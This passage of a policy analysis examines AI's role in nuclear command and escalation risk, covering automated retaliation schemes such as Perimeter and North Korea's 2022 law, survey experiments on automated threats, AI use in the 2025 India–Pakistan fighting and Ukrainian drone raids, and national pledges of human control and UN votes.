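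In the law, "automatically" probably means that people would carry out a standing order, not that a machine would launch the weapons. 38 North's *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022) notes that a command organisation appointed by Kim is to assist him from the decision to its execution. The paper expects a prepared order to fire whatever weapons are available from set sites at set targets. This would suit Kim, who has often replaced his generals and might create a rival by naming a successor. But it would leave the survivors with no plan for limiting or ending the war.

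Rostker thinks the danger is greatest during the change from peace to war. Kim probably keeps warheads apart from missiles in peacetime and trusts few officers with them. In a crisis, he might have to give lower-level commanders permission to fire if they lost contact with him. They might then mistake a communications failure for his death.

A revised constitution has since made delegation more explicit. Article 89 says that Kim may delegate the authority to use nuclear forces to a nuclear command. *North Korea drops new constitution* (Cole, 2026) reported that North Korea published the text online on 11 November 2026. South Korea had released a version in May, and 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) judged that the article probably codified existing plans, which it traced to the 2022 law. The site's 2022 analysis had found no intention in that law to delegate launch authority. The constitution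 supports the later reading, but under both readings people still make the decision to launch.

North Korea's automatic clause predates the American and Israeli strikes on Iran's leaders by more than three years, although some press reports in May 2026 treated it as new. The strikes may explain why North Korea put more emphasis on the policy. In The News' *North Korea will fire nuclear weapon if Kim is killed*, the historian Andrei Lankov called them a "wake-up call".

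| System or rule | What starts it | What people still do | Modern AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perimeter | Signs of nuclear explosions and lost contact with the General Staff | Switch it on and, by most accounts, decide whether to launch | None; it followed fixed rules |
| Poseidon | A launch order, as far as is known | Authorise the launch | None confirmed |
| North Korea's 2022 law | An attack that endangers the command system | Pass on and carry out a prepared order | None known |

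### Horowitz's hypothesis

These cases show that frightened governments are interested in automation, but not that any government has given modern AI a role in launching nuclear weapons. Horowitz's view is that confidence in a second-strike force discourages risky uses of AI, which suggests that a state is more likely to give AI that role if it expects to lose its weapons or leaders in the first minutes of a war. Such a state has more to gain from speed, and so more reason to accept an unreliable system, than one confident that it could still retaliate.

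He combines this with three stages in people's trust in a new technology. In the first, they expect too much of it. In 2003, American Patriot missile crews fired on friendly aircraft partly because they trusted the system's identification of targets. Nuclear forces would face the greatest danger at this stage, because officers might give an unproven algorithm a task such as missile warning and stop checking its results.

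Militaries often distrust a new technology even as it improves. For example, Union generals in the American Civil War preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles although better repeating rifles were available. A military that distrusted good warning software could lose time it needed to expose a false alarm. However, Horowitz thinks a little too much distrust might be useful in missile warning, because it keeps people checking the software's output.

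In the third stage, calibration, experience brings expectations into line with what the technology can do. Training can speed this up, and an accident can set it back. One country can be at several stages at once, with enthusiasts in its drone units and sceptics in its missile forces.

The risk of accidents also depends on how quickly AI improves. Horowitz expects fewer accidents if it becomes reliable quickly, or if it improves so slowly that armed forces do not adopt it. The worst case is AI that commanders are eager to use before it is reliable enough to trust, as is true of much of today's military AI.

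Dictators have a further motive to automate retaliation because they often fear that their own officers will refuse an order or join a coup. Horowitz therefore thinks autocracies may accept more risk than democracies with similar forces. Fear of disloyalty can also discourage automation if a dictator does not trust the engineers who write and maintain the software.

Horowitz names only the United States, Russia, North Korea and Pakistan in this part of his argument. The table extends his reasoning to all nine nuclear-armed states.

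| State | Likely confidence in its ability to retaliate | Temptation to automate launch |
|---|---|---|
| United States | High; many submarines at sea | Low |
| United Kingdom | High while its patrolling submarine stays hidden | Low, though it has no second force to fall back on |
| France | High; submarines and aircraft | Low |
| Russia | High for its weapons, lower for its leaders and communications | Moderate; it has already built Perimeter |
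| China | Rising, with new silos and warning satellites | Falling, unless distrust of officers outweighs it |
| India | Moderate and rising as it adds submarines | Low to moderate |
| Pakistan | Lower; land-based forces close to India | Higher, though it could delegate to officers instead |
| Israel | Unclear; probably higher if its submarines carry nuclear weapons | Unclear |
| North Korea | Lowest | Highest |

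Russia is the hardest case for the hypothesis because it has a large and varied arsenal, yet has gone further with automation than any other state. Horowitz attributes its interest in uncrewed weapons to its conventional weakness against the United States, which could make it rely on nuclear weapons sooner. Perimeter suggests that a state may also automate because it doubts that anyone could order a launch, even if it is sure that many of its missiles would survive. Confidence in the command system therefore needs to be measured separately.

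The hypothesis would be in doubt if the United States or France automated launch decisions while their submarines remained secure. It would also lose support if North Korea and Pakistan had suitable technology for many years, still feared a disarming strike, and kept relying on people. If China automated more even as its confidence grew, regime type might be the better explanation. Researchers would need to judge each state's confidence from its forces and communications before looking at its use of AI. Otherwise they could explain any result by deciding afterwards that the state must have felt secure or insecure. Even a careful test would be weak, because there are only nine nuclear-armed states and much of the evidence is secret.

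### Are automated threats more believable?

Perimeter was for retaliation after a nuclear attack, but a state could also use automation to get its way in a crisis. A threat to start a nuclear war over a limited dispute is hard to believe, because carrying it out would probably be suicidal. That would not stop a computer from carrying it out. Handing the decision to a computer resembles throwing the steering wheel out of the car in a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses.

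*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) tested this idea in three British surveys. Respondents read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Putin had threatened to fire at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In one version, Putin kept the final decision. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's warning sensors detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

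| | First public survey | Second public survey | Members of Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | September 2023 | February 2024 | October 2024 |
| Respondents | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Versions each person read | One | One, without the sentence on who makes the final decision | Both, in random order |
| Expected chance that Russia would carry out its threat | 12.3 points higher with automation | Higher with automation | No significant difference; about 39 per cent for both |
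| Support for defying the threat | Lower with automation | Slightly lower, but not statistically significant | About 9 points lower with automation |
| Expected chance of accidental nuclear use | Over 13 points higher with automation | Higher with automation | No significant difference |

In the first survey, 20 per cent of people strongly opposed defying the automated threat, while 10.9 per cent strongly opposed defying the ordinary one. Even so, between 42 and 47 per cent supported military action in each version. Automation did not significantly change how threatening Russia seemed, or people's support for more military spending or for giving up Britain's nuclear weapons. Opinions on these were already too lopsided to change much.

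The politicians were more willing to back down even though they did not think an attack was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates and wanted to avoid the worst outcome. They may also have found it easier to justify retreat to voters by pointing to an unprecedented machine. The experiment's results are consistent with both explanations.

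*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), an August article for a wider audience, says that automation made threats more credible and respondents more willing to back down. That is a fair summary of the first survey, but it oversimplifies the results of all three. The experiments give some evidence that automation offers an advantage, but the respondents all came from one country and imagined a single crisis.

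### Accidents, control and proof

Perimeter's sensors monitored Soviet soil for nuclear explosions, which are hard to mistake for anything else. The imagined Russian system would react to a missile launch or aircraft, so it could start a war over a false alarm or a misread flight. AI might help interpret such ambiguous signals, but AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* stresses that engineers have long struggled to make AI resist deliberately misleading inputs. A third country could try to trigger the system, or an enemy could disable it before attacking.

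The speed of automated retaliation would leave little time to correct a mistake, and nobody could undo a nuclear strike. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading helped wipe about a trillion dollars off American share prices within minutes, though prices recovered the same day.

Leaders may also refuse automation because they want to make the decision themselves. A president who has switched on an automatic system can no longer bargain over what happens if the enemy crosses the line, or call off the retaliation after learning that the crossing was an accident. An override would restore some control but weaken the threat, because the enemy could expect the president to use it. This problem is less severe for a system like Perimeter, which takes effect only when the leaders may be dead.

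The enemy also has to believe that the system is on. A government could demonstrate it in a test, but could switch the software off an hour later without anyone noticing. Schwartz and Horowitz removed this doubt from their survey scenario by having intelligence agencies confirm the threat. If people thought there was only a 30 per cent chance that the system was on, and its effect shrank in proportion, the 12.3-point gain in the first survey would fall to about 4 points.

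Russia might find even that doubt useful. In *Waltzing into uncertainty*, Zatsepina (2026) describes a Russian approach to deterrence that deliberately uses ambiguity and coercive signals, though she makes no claim about AI in Russia's nuclear command. Moscow could hint that a machine would decide whether to retaliate while Putin kept that decision himself. Such a bluff would avoid the risk of a software error, but NATO might put its own forces on higher alert in response.

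## Faster conventional war and strikes near nuclear forces

A state that keeps AI out of its nuclear forces can still come closer to nuclear war because of AI in its own or an enemy's conventional forces. In SIPRI's *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025), Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer describe how this could happen. The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 and Ukraine's attacks on Russian bombers and radars give some evidence of how likely it is.

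### From a conventional target to a nuclear decision

Targeting software lets an army find and hit more targets each day, so the losing side loses faster. Diplomats then have less time to arrange a ceasefire, and a government that relies on nuclear weapons to make up for weak conventional forces may have to consider using them sooner. Its advisers may also rely on software to judge what the enemy intends, a task at which Chernavskikh and Palayer consider AI weak.

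A second danger is entanglement, the sharing of sites, sensors or communications by nuclear and conventional forces. American warning satellites, for example, are used to detect both nuclear and conventional attacks. An enemy that blinded them to get conventional missiles through would also make it harder for the United States to detect a nuclear attack. Russia's Iskander launchers can fire missiles with either kind of warhead, so an army that destroyed one to protect its troops might also destroy a nuclear weapon. Specialists call it inadvertent escalation when an attacker strikes deliberately but crosses the enemy's nuclear threshold without expecting to.

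Faster targeting makes this mistake easier to make. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four specialists check proposed targets for links to nuclear forces and spend 15 minutes on each. In a ten-hour day they can check 160. If software proposes 1,000 targets a day, they have less than two and a half minutes for each. The software could flag nuclear sites automatically, but only if someone had listed them, and states keep many of these sites secret.

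### The India–Pakistan conflict of May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 civilians near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India attacked nine sites that it linked to militant groups. *Four Days in May* (Stimson Center, 2025), by the political scientist Christopher Clary, reconstructs the next four days. For the first time, India used cruise missiles against Pakistan and Pakistan fired conventionally armed ballistic missiles at India. Both sides also attacked with drones. Pakistan publicly denied its early drone attacks, so many Pakistanis saw India's retaliation against Pakistani radars as new aggression.

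On the night of 9–10 May, India struck at least 11 military sites, including Nur Khan air base in Rawalpindi. The base is in the same large military area as the Strategic Plans Division, which plans for Pakistan's nuclear forces, but the division's offices are more than a kilometre away. Clary concludes that India may have been knocking on doors but "remained several doors away from the nuclear one". He found very little evidence for a rumour that India had also hit a nuclear storage site in the Kirana Hills, and the Indian Air Force denied hitting it.

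A kilometre is a wide margin for an accurate cruise missile, but an officer who hears the explosion cannot know where the next missile will land. Indian media reported that intercepted messages showed Pakistani concern about further attacks on the command system. The report served India's interests, but such concern would have been reasonable.

The next morning's diplomacy shows how long it can take to arrange a ceasefire. Times below are local to Pakistan and come mostly from Clary's reconstruction.

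| Time on 10 May | Event |
|---|---|
| About 2:30 am | India strikes Nur Khan |
| 7:30 am | Reuters reports that Pakistan's prime minister has called a meeting of the body that oversees nuclear weapons |
| By 8:00 am | US Secretary of State Marco Rubio has spoken to Pakistan's army chief |
| 8:45 am | Pakistan's head of military operations tries to call his Indian counterpart, who does not answer |
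| By 10:30 am | Pakistan's defence minister says no nuclear meeting is scheduled |
| 12:45 pm | The two heads of military operations speak briefly |
| 3:00 pm | They agree on a ceasefire |

The agreement came twelve and a half hours after the strike. If software had let India assess the damage and prepare another wave of attacks every six hours, it could have struck twice more, at 8:30 am and 2:30 pm. India could still have chosen to wait, as it did. But Pakistan would have had to decide whether to hold back without knowing what India would do, and Clary thinks neither side could have been sure whose turn it was to respond.

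### Thirty to forty-five seconds

In July 2025 Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, told a Pakistani news channel that the armed forces had "only 30-45 seconds" to judge whether the missile approaching Nur Khan might be nuclear. He said a misunderstanding could have led to a nuclear war. NDTV's *Had 30-45 Seconds To React* (2025) reported the interview in India.

The missile was a BrahMos, which India developed with Russia. It flies at nearly three times the speed of sound, or roughly a kilometre a second, so even from 150 kilometres away it would have needed about two and a half minutes to reach the base. Sanaullah's figure therefore makes sense only as the time left after Pakistani radars had detected the missile or officers had worked out where it was heading. Outsiders cannot check the figure, and he had a political interest in stressing the danger of India's attack.

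Even with more time, officers could not have told whether the missile was nuclear, because nuclear and conventional missiles can look the same on radar. India classes the BrahMos as conventional, but Pakistani analysts argue it could carry a small nuclear warhead. Officers had to judge from the circumstances, including three days of conventional fighting and India's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. Pakistan also normally stores its warheads apart from its missiles, so it could hardly have launched a nuclear weapon within 45 seconds.

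Su and colleagues conclude from Sanaullah's statement that Pakistan has a significant incentive to use AI to speed up its nuclear response. Software might identify the type of missile and its likely target a little sooner, but it could not identify the warhead. Pakistan would be safer if its forces could absorb a strike and respond later.

### Did AI guide the missile?

Su and colleagues also state that the BrahMos missiles had AI-based guidance and target recognition, but their source is weak support for this claim. They cite *Crisis by Confusion*, an essay by Zahir Kazmi from the Pakistani Center for International Strategic Studies. Kazmi writes that AI upgrades for the missile are "reportedly being explored", but in his conclusion he refers to its "AI-enhanced guidance" as if it already existed. He is also the arms control adviser at Pakistan's Strategic Plans Division, so he has relevant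 expertise and a reason to present Indian weapons as dangerous.

Lieutenant General Rajiv Kumar Sahni, who ran the Indian army's information systems during the conflict, described a different use of AI. He said 23 applications combined intelligence, helped plan strikes and assessed the damage. According to ThePrint's *Op Sindoor is India’s first AI-enabled operation*, the army trained its models on 26 years of data and could predict the location of a gun or missile unit near the border with 94 per cent accuracy. Sahni did not explain how the army measured this accuracy. In Rediff's *How AI Led the Charge in Op Sindoor* (2025), he said that the system also tracked Pakistani sensors and the units they belonged to, and that people stayed involved in decisions throughout.

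Clary attributes India's success on 10 May to decoy drones, drones that home in on radar signals, and several kinds of long-range missile. His explanation does not depend on AI guiding the missiles. AI probably helped the Indian army find targets, but there is no good evidence that it steered the missile that hit Nur Khan.

The Indian army's software may matter more for nuclear risk than a smarter BrahMos missile would. Pakistan's Nasr missile, developed for tactical nuclear use, has a range of only 70 kilometres and would have to operate near the front. A program that finds missile units there could list a Nasr launcher with the conventional ones. Jamming sensors could also raise nuclear risk. India's Press Information Bureau says that the air force jammed Pakistan's air defences on the first night. If the same radars help Pakistan tell a limited raid from a larger attack, jamming them makes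 misjudgement more likely.

In August 2025 Pakistan announced an Army Rocket Force with its own command for conventional missiles. This could reduce entanglement by making it clearer which launchers are nuclear, if India can tell the two forces apart and believes the separation is real.

### Ukrainian attacks on Russian bombers and radars

Ukraine has attacked bombers that can carry Russian nuclear weapons because Russia was using such bombers to fire conventional missiles at Ukrainian cities. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine launched small drones at them from trucks hidden near several Russian air bases. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that about 20 were hit and around ten of those destroyed.

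AI played a supporting role in the raid. Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) cites reports that Ukraine trained software on old Russian aircraft in a museum to aim at the planes' weak spots. The drones navigated with ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot that could keep them on course if the pilot lost the signal. The defence publisher Janes thinks pilots probably steered by hand near the targets. It also quotes Ukraine's security service as saying that some drones lost contact and used AI to continue along a planned route, and that their warheads detonated automatically when they reached a designated target.

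These accounts are compatible if pilots flew most of the drones and software took over when the link failed. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) likewise found that drones with machine learning still generally needed an operator to identify targets and adapt to new conditions. Ukraine's main advantage was surprise, which it gained by smuggling the drones close to the bases.

The evidence that AI was used is even weaker for the attacks on early-warning radars. In May 2024, Ukrainian drones damaged a radar at Armavir in southern Russia and attacked another near Orsk. Su and colleagues attribute strikes on radars to AI-guided drones, but the article they cite is about the raid on the air bases. A radar station does not move, so a drone can reach it with ordinary navigation and a set of coordinates.

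These attacks still show how entanglement works. Ukraine had no nuclear weapons with which to strike first, but a damaged radar leaves Russia with less warning of an attack by anyone, including the United States. Russia's published doctrine allows nuclear use after an attack on critical sites that would undermine its ability to retaliate. Russia did not use nuclear weapons, but in November 2024 it revised the doctrine to add drones to the aerospace attacks that could justify doing so. The growing number of Ukrainian drone attacks probably influenced that change, whether or not the drones used AI.

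### How reassuring is the record?

A sceptic could argue that AI adds little to the danger of fast conventional defeat, because planners have long taken that danger into account. During the Cold War, NATO expected that Soviet tanks might break through in Germany within days and planned to use tactical nuclear weapons if they did. Pakistan similarly threatens nuclear use at several levels to make up for India's larger conventional forces (Sood 2026, *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow*).

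But these plans respond to rapid defeat by threatening to use nuclear weapons, so leaders would face that decision sooner if defeat came faster. The plans also focus on lost territory, which officers can track on a map over hours or days. A strike that disables a radar or lands near a headquarters is harder to interpret and leaves less time to do so.

Both sides' restraint in May 2025 is stronger evidence for the sceptic. Sood finds that neither India nor Pakistan made nuclear threats, apart from the brief confusion over the meeting of Pakistan's nuclear authority. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How the bomb failed to deliver security in Pakistan* (2026) notes that Pakistan's official commemorations a year later played down nuclear weapons.

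Pakistan had also held back in March 2022, when India accidentally fired an unarmed BrahMos missile that landed about 124 kilometres inside Pakistan. According to an analysis in South Asian Voices, an online magazine, Pakistan showed restraint because there was only one missile, it was heading for an unimportant place, and the countries were at peace. None of these conditions applied at Nur Khan, yet Pakistan again avoided a nuclear response. These cases are too few to rely on, according to the same analysis.

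A simple calculation supports that warning. If each of two crises had a 10 per cent chance of nuclear use, there would be an 81 per cent chance that neither led to it (0.9 × 0.9). At 30 per cent each, the chance would still be about half. The record is evidence against the claim that a strike near nuclear forces will probably start a nuclear war, but it cannot show that the risk is small enough to accept.

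Success may also encourage governments to go further. Akhtar (2026), in *Stability Under Pressure*, argues that deterrence did not collapse in the crisis, but that India is testing how much force it can use, assuming Pakistan will absorb the punishment. On 12 May 2025, Prime Minister Narendra Modi said that India had only paused its operation and would not distinguish between terrorists and governments that sponsor them. Sood takes this as a warning that India's first strikes in the next crisis may not be limited to militant sites.

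The most dangerous case, which neither conflict tested, is a fast conventional war between two nuclear-armed states, at least one of which is prepared to launch on warning. A war between China and the United States over Taiwan could fit that description. China's DF-26 missile can threaten American ships and the bases on Guam, so American forces would want to find and destroy its launchers early. Because the missile can carry a conventional or nuclear warhead, software that found those launchers quickly could also lead American forces to destroy part of China's nuclear arsenal. Chinese leaders would then have to decide, perhaps within minutes, whether the United States had done so intentionally.

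## Pledges of human control and arms control talks

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said publicly that, however they use AI, people will keep control of their nuclear weapons. Israel and North Korea have not. These statements are the closest thing to an international rule on AI in nuclear forces, but no treaty contains them, and some cover little more than the final decision to launch.

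### The wording of the pledges

In August 2022 the United States, Britain and France made the pledge with the most demanding wording, in a joint paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). They promised to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" their decisions on using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise to the warnings and advice a leader receives before deciding. About 60 governments, including Pakistan's, endorsed the same language at a summit in Seoul in September 2024.

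Two months after the Seoul summit, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their statement is narrower, covering only the decision itself, but it was the first such joint statement by two rival nuclear powers. The wording in the table comes from the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026.

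| State | Latest statement | Key words | What they cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | National report to the NPT conference, May 2026 | A human "in the loop" for "informing and executing" the president's decisions | Advice before the decision and orders after it |
| Russia | National report to the same conference | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role" | Nuclear weapons in general, without naming any task |
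| China | Arms control white paper, November 2025 | "human beings take the ultimate responsibility" | All "relevant weapons systems", not only nuclear ones |
| United Kingdom | Seoul summit text, September 2024, repeating the 2022 joint paper | "human control and involvement" in critical actions | Advice, decision and orders |
| France | National report to the NPT conference, 2026, recalling the 2022 joint paper | As for Britain | As for Britain |
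| India | Speech to the Conference on Disarmament, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | Decisions |
| Pakistan | Reply to a UN resolution on military AI | "a principle Pakistan supports" | Decisions on nuclear use |
| Israel | None | | |
| North Korea | None | | |

The United States has kept its pledge of human control under a new president, with small changes. Biden's 2022 nuclear review promised a human in the loop for all critical actions. The Trump administration promises one "in all cases", without mentioning critical actions. The new version could be read as stricter, because it allows no exceptions, or looser, because one person at one point might satisfy it. Congress has also declared in statute that it is US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions.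 Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board cannot waive statutes, but this one states a principle and does not forbid any particular system.

Russian officials wrote in their 2026 report that the country's highest leaders strictly oversee its nuclear weapons. Kimball (2026), who directs the Arms Control Association, quotes another line that calls this approach "an immutable constant" in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*. Yet in December 2024 Russia told the UN that it opposed terms such as "meaningful human control" and "explainability" in international agreements, because international law does not clearly define them. This objection is fair, but the term "decisive role" is no clearer.

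China's phrase "ultimate responsibility" concerns who answers for an action, and a commander can be responsible for a system that acted without anyone's approval. However, the Chinese white paper also says that people must control the weapons to prevent unauthorised actions.

Pakistan urged "all nuclear-weapon states" to endorse human control, but in the language of the NPT that term covers only the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, not Pakistan itself. Pakistan's endorsement of the Seoul text is a firmer commitment. India's pledge is a single sentence from its foreign secretary, Vikram Misri.

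Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons, so it cannot pledge to keep them under human control. North Korea's 2022 law gives Kim Jong Un sole authority over the country's nuclear weapons, which is a form of human control, but it also provides for automatic retaliation.

### What the words leave open

Suppose software combines satellite and radar data and gives an officer a 95 per cent probability of attack. A language model then drafts three responses, none of which is to wait. The president picks one and an officer sends the order. This would be consistent with the Biden–Xi statement and with India's, because a person made the decision. It might breach the 2022 joint paper, but only if the signatories considered the software's work "critical" and the officer's part in that work too small to count as "involvement". The signatories have not published a test for either term.

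Since 2012, the Pentagon has defined "human in the loop" to mean that a person must select and authorise each target before a weapon engages it. A person "on the loop" can stop the weapon but does not have to approve its action. The Pentagon's definition works for a gun or a missile but is little help in judging an intelligence summary or a ranked list of options, which engage no targets. Su and colleagues found that governments may equate human control with being in the loop, on the loop or something else, and have yet to define which actions people must oversee.

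Admiral Richard Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission because they help analyse and interpret vast streams of data. Two months later, the US government promised to keep a human in the loop. Both statements can be true if people check what the software produces. Correll's remark shows that a pledge covering only the final decision would miss much of what the command uses AI for. It does not show that AI has a part in warning or launch, because Strategic Command also does much work unrelated to either.

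None of the seven statements mentions targeting. Kimball is concerned about "adaptive targeting", in which software proposes new targets as a war develops. A president could approve a strike without knowing that a program had chosen half of its targets. Automation bias among the officers who reviewed the list would make the president's approval an even weaker check on the software.

The pledges also permit some dangerous arrangements that involve no AI. Under both Perimeter and North Korea's 2022 law, people would probably carry out the launch, but the leader who might have recognised a false alarm would be dead or out of contact.

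Perry World House observes that governments have found it relatively easy to disavow an algorithm that launches weapons by itself, though none has formally committed to renouncing one. Few commanders want such an algorithm, so governments lose little by disavowing it. A promise to keep AI out of warning or targeting would require them to give up tools they are buying now.

### Summits and United Nations votes

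Governments have discussed military AI most fully at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The United States and China both joined a general call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. China did not endorse the more specific Seoul text in 2024. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed the final document, and the United States and China did not. Kimball thinks the summits cover too many subjects to deal properly with nuclear weapons.

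The State Department's 2023 draft of a political declaration on military AI included the 2022 joint paper's promise to keep human control over nuclear weapons, but the published version left it out. Kimball says that diplomatic efforts to win more countries' support for the declaration have stalled under Trump.

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command systems (80/23), proposed by Mexico. According to a United Nations summary, the Assembly demanded "human control and oversight" of these systems, with or without AI, until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. It also urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies that put this into practice. No nuclear-armed state voted for the resolution. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* records 118 votes in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions.

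The Assembly also adopted a broader resolution on AI in the military domain by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The UN summary lists only the states that opposed it or abstained, so the table cannot show which of the others voted in favour and which were absent.

| State | Main AI aim | Resolution on nuclear command | Resolution on military AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Primacy | Against | Against |
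| China | Leadership and adoption | Abstained | In favour or absent |
| Russia | Independence | Against | Against |
| United Kingdom | Adoption | Against | In favour or absent |
| France | Independence | Against | In favour or absent |
| India | Adoption | Abstained | In favour or absent |
| Pakistan | Adoption and independence | Abstained | In favour or absent |
| Israel | Regional advantage | Against | Against |
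| North Korea | Military advantage | Against | Against |

The six nuclear-armed states that voted against the nuclear resolution had already voted against the draft in committee, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. The resolution placed the subject on the provisional agenda of the Assembly's next session, which opened in September 2026, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026). Kimball describes the informal exchanges that followed from the broader resolution as inconclusive.

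Talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human input, produced slightly more. Euronews' *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms* (2026) reported on 20 November that Russia was holding up the talks as their deadline neared. The talks ended with 128 countries promising to develop new rules within two years, according to CNA's *AI arms safety* (2026), which names the United States, Russia and Israel as the opponents of a stronger text. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) adds that the countries left open whether the rules would be legally binding.

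Two weeks later, at a UN conference, the 75 countries that have committed to abolishing nuclear weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to keep theirs under human control. These countries are the most willing to adopt a rule about AI in nuclear command, but they have no nuclear command systems of their own. *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* (Lederer, 2026) reported that all nine nuclear-armed states had boycotted the conference.

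### New START, the NPT and direct talks

Older nuclear agreements have weakened at the same time. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year, during which inspectors could choose a missile at short notice and count its warheads. The inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the limits for another year if Washington did the same, but no new treaty replaced New START.

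Perry World House attributes the failure to extend the limits mainly to Russia's war in Ukraine and American worries about China's growing arsenal, and does not mention AI as a cause. But the treaty's end could make AI more destabilising, because planners who know less about the enemy's missiles have more reason to assume the worst about its AI too.

Kimball wants the five nuclear-weapon states to freeze their strategic launchers at current numbers. He counts fewer than 800 each for the United States and Russia, about 550 for China (including silos without missiles), and about 96 for Britain and France together. Satellites could verify most of the freeze. China would probably object, since it has long argued that the two largest nuclear powers should cut their arsenals first.

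The NPT review conference ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, the third in a row to fail to produce one. The United States and Russia included their promises of human control in their national reports, but the conference could not turn these promises into a common commitment. According to Kimball, the five nuclear-weapon states had text removed that would have committed them to begin disarmament negotiations, or even to pursue discussions urgently. The US delegation focused on China's build-up and said it had proposed strategic stability talks among several countries. Kimball thought the offer was too vague to produce results soon.

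The five nuclear-weapon states have consulted one another on nuclear matters since 2009, and in 2015 they published a shared glossary of nuclear terms under Chinese leadership. The same format would suit a definition of human control. In September 2026, however, the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* reported that they had still held no sustained discussions on how to carry out the principle.

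American and Chinese officials held their governments' first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, six months before the Biden–Xi statement. In July 2026 they also discussed distillation. That dispute concerns companies' money and national advantage, and the two governments could settle it without either describing its nuclear command system. The Arms Control Association's assessment predates the meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026.

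### Do national AI aims explain these positions?

Wanting to lead in AI is a poor predictor of how the nuclear-armed states voted on the two resolutions, though nine states are too few for statistical analysis. Of the two states that most want to lead, the United States voted against both resolutions and China opposed neither. Of the seven others, five voted against the nuclear resolution and three against the broader one.

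Trump's call for global dominance in AI helps to explain the American arguments against the UN resolution on military AI. US diplomats warned that the resolution could lead to a "global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" over the technology. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* connects this warning with Trump's call. His speech to the UN in September 2026, in which he rejected global control, supports that reading.

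But Biden, too, wanted the United States to lead in AI, and his government endorsed the Seoul text and made the statement with Xi. When the General Assembly passed its first resolution on military AI in 2024, only Russia and North Korea voted against it. The American aim stayed much the same, but the votes changed because the administrations disagreed about whether international rules would protect the country's lead or threaten it.

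The pursuit of primacy does not explain why Britain and France opposed the nuclear resolution. Neither expects to lead the world in AI, and both had already promised human control in some of the strongest language available. Neither opposed the broader resolution, so they probably objected to something about the nuclear text rather than to rules on AI.

One likely reason for opposition to the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) is secrecy. The Assembly wanted governments to explain how they would keep their systems under human control, which could show an enemy where to attack them. Another likely reason is the preamble, which describes the total elimination of nuclear weapons as the only absolute guarantee against their use. Governments that rely on deterrence often vote against such language, whatever else the text contains. *The UNGA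 Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, identifies rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states as limits on the resolution.

Difficulty of verification cannot explain a vote against the resolution, because General Assembly resolutions are not legally binding and involve no inspections. A government could have supported this one and changed nothing. Verification matters more to how far other states can rely on a pledge afterwards. Indian planners cannot check what software Pakistan uses in its command posts, so Pakistan's support for human control gives India little reassurance.

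Russia is willing to let the UN discuss civilian AI, where American companies are ahead, but not Russian weapons. This also suggests that military secrecy and freedom of action matter more to Russia than an objection to UN rules on AI. In November 2026 a UN committee approved a Russian draft on governing AI by 79 votes to 57. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that North Korea co-sponsored the draft and that it excluded military uses. The United States and the European Union objected, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026).

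China's position may depend on its being second in AI, since a state that wants to lead but is still behind can gain from rules that restrain the leader. China's support for the UN as the main forum for AI is consistent with that motive, and also with a sincere fear of losing control of the technology. If China took the lead and still supported limits, sincere fear would be a more plausible explanation.

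### Agreements on incidents and safety reviews

A confidence-building measure is a modest agreed step, such as a notification or an exchange of information, meant to prevent war by accident or misunderstanding. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* contrasts such measures with treaties that limit or reduce weapons. Perry World House thinks agreements covering both AI and nuclear weapons may be easier to reach than other agreements in either field. Armed forces absorb new technology slowly, so an agreement would not go out of date with each new model. Commercial testing standards are also partly public, so governments could refer to them without revealing secret programmes.

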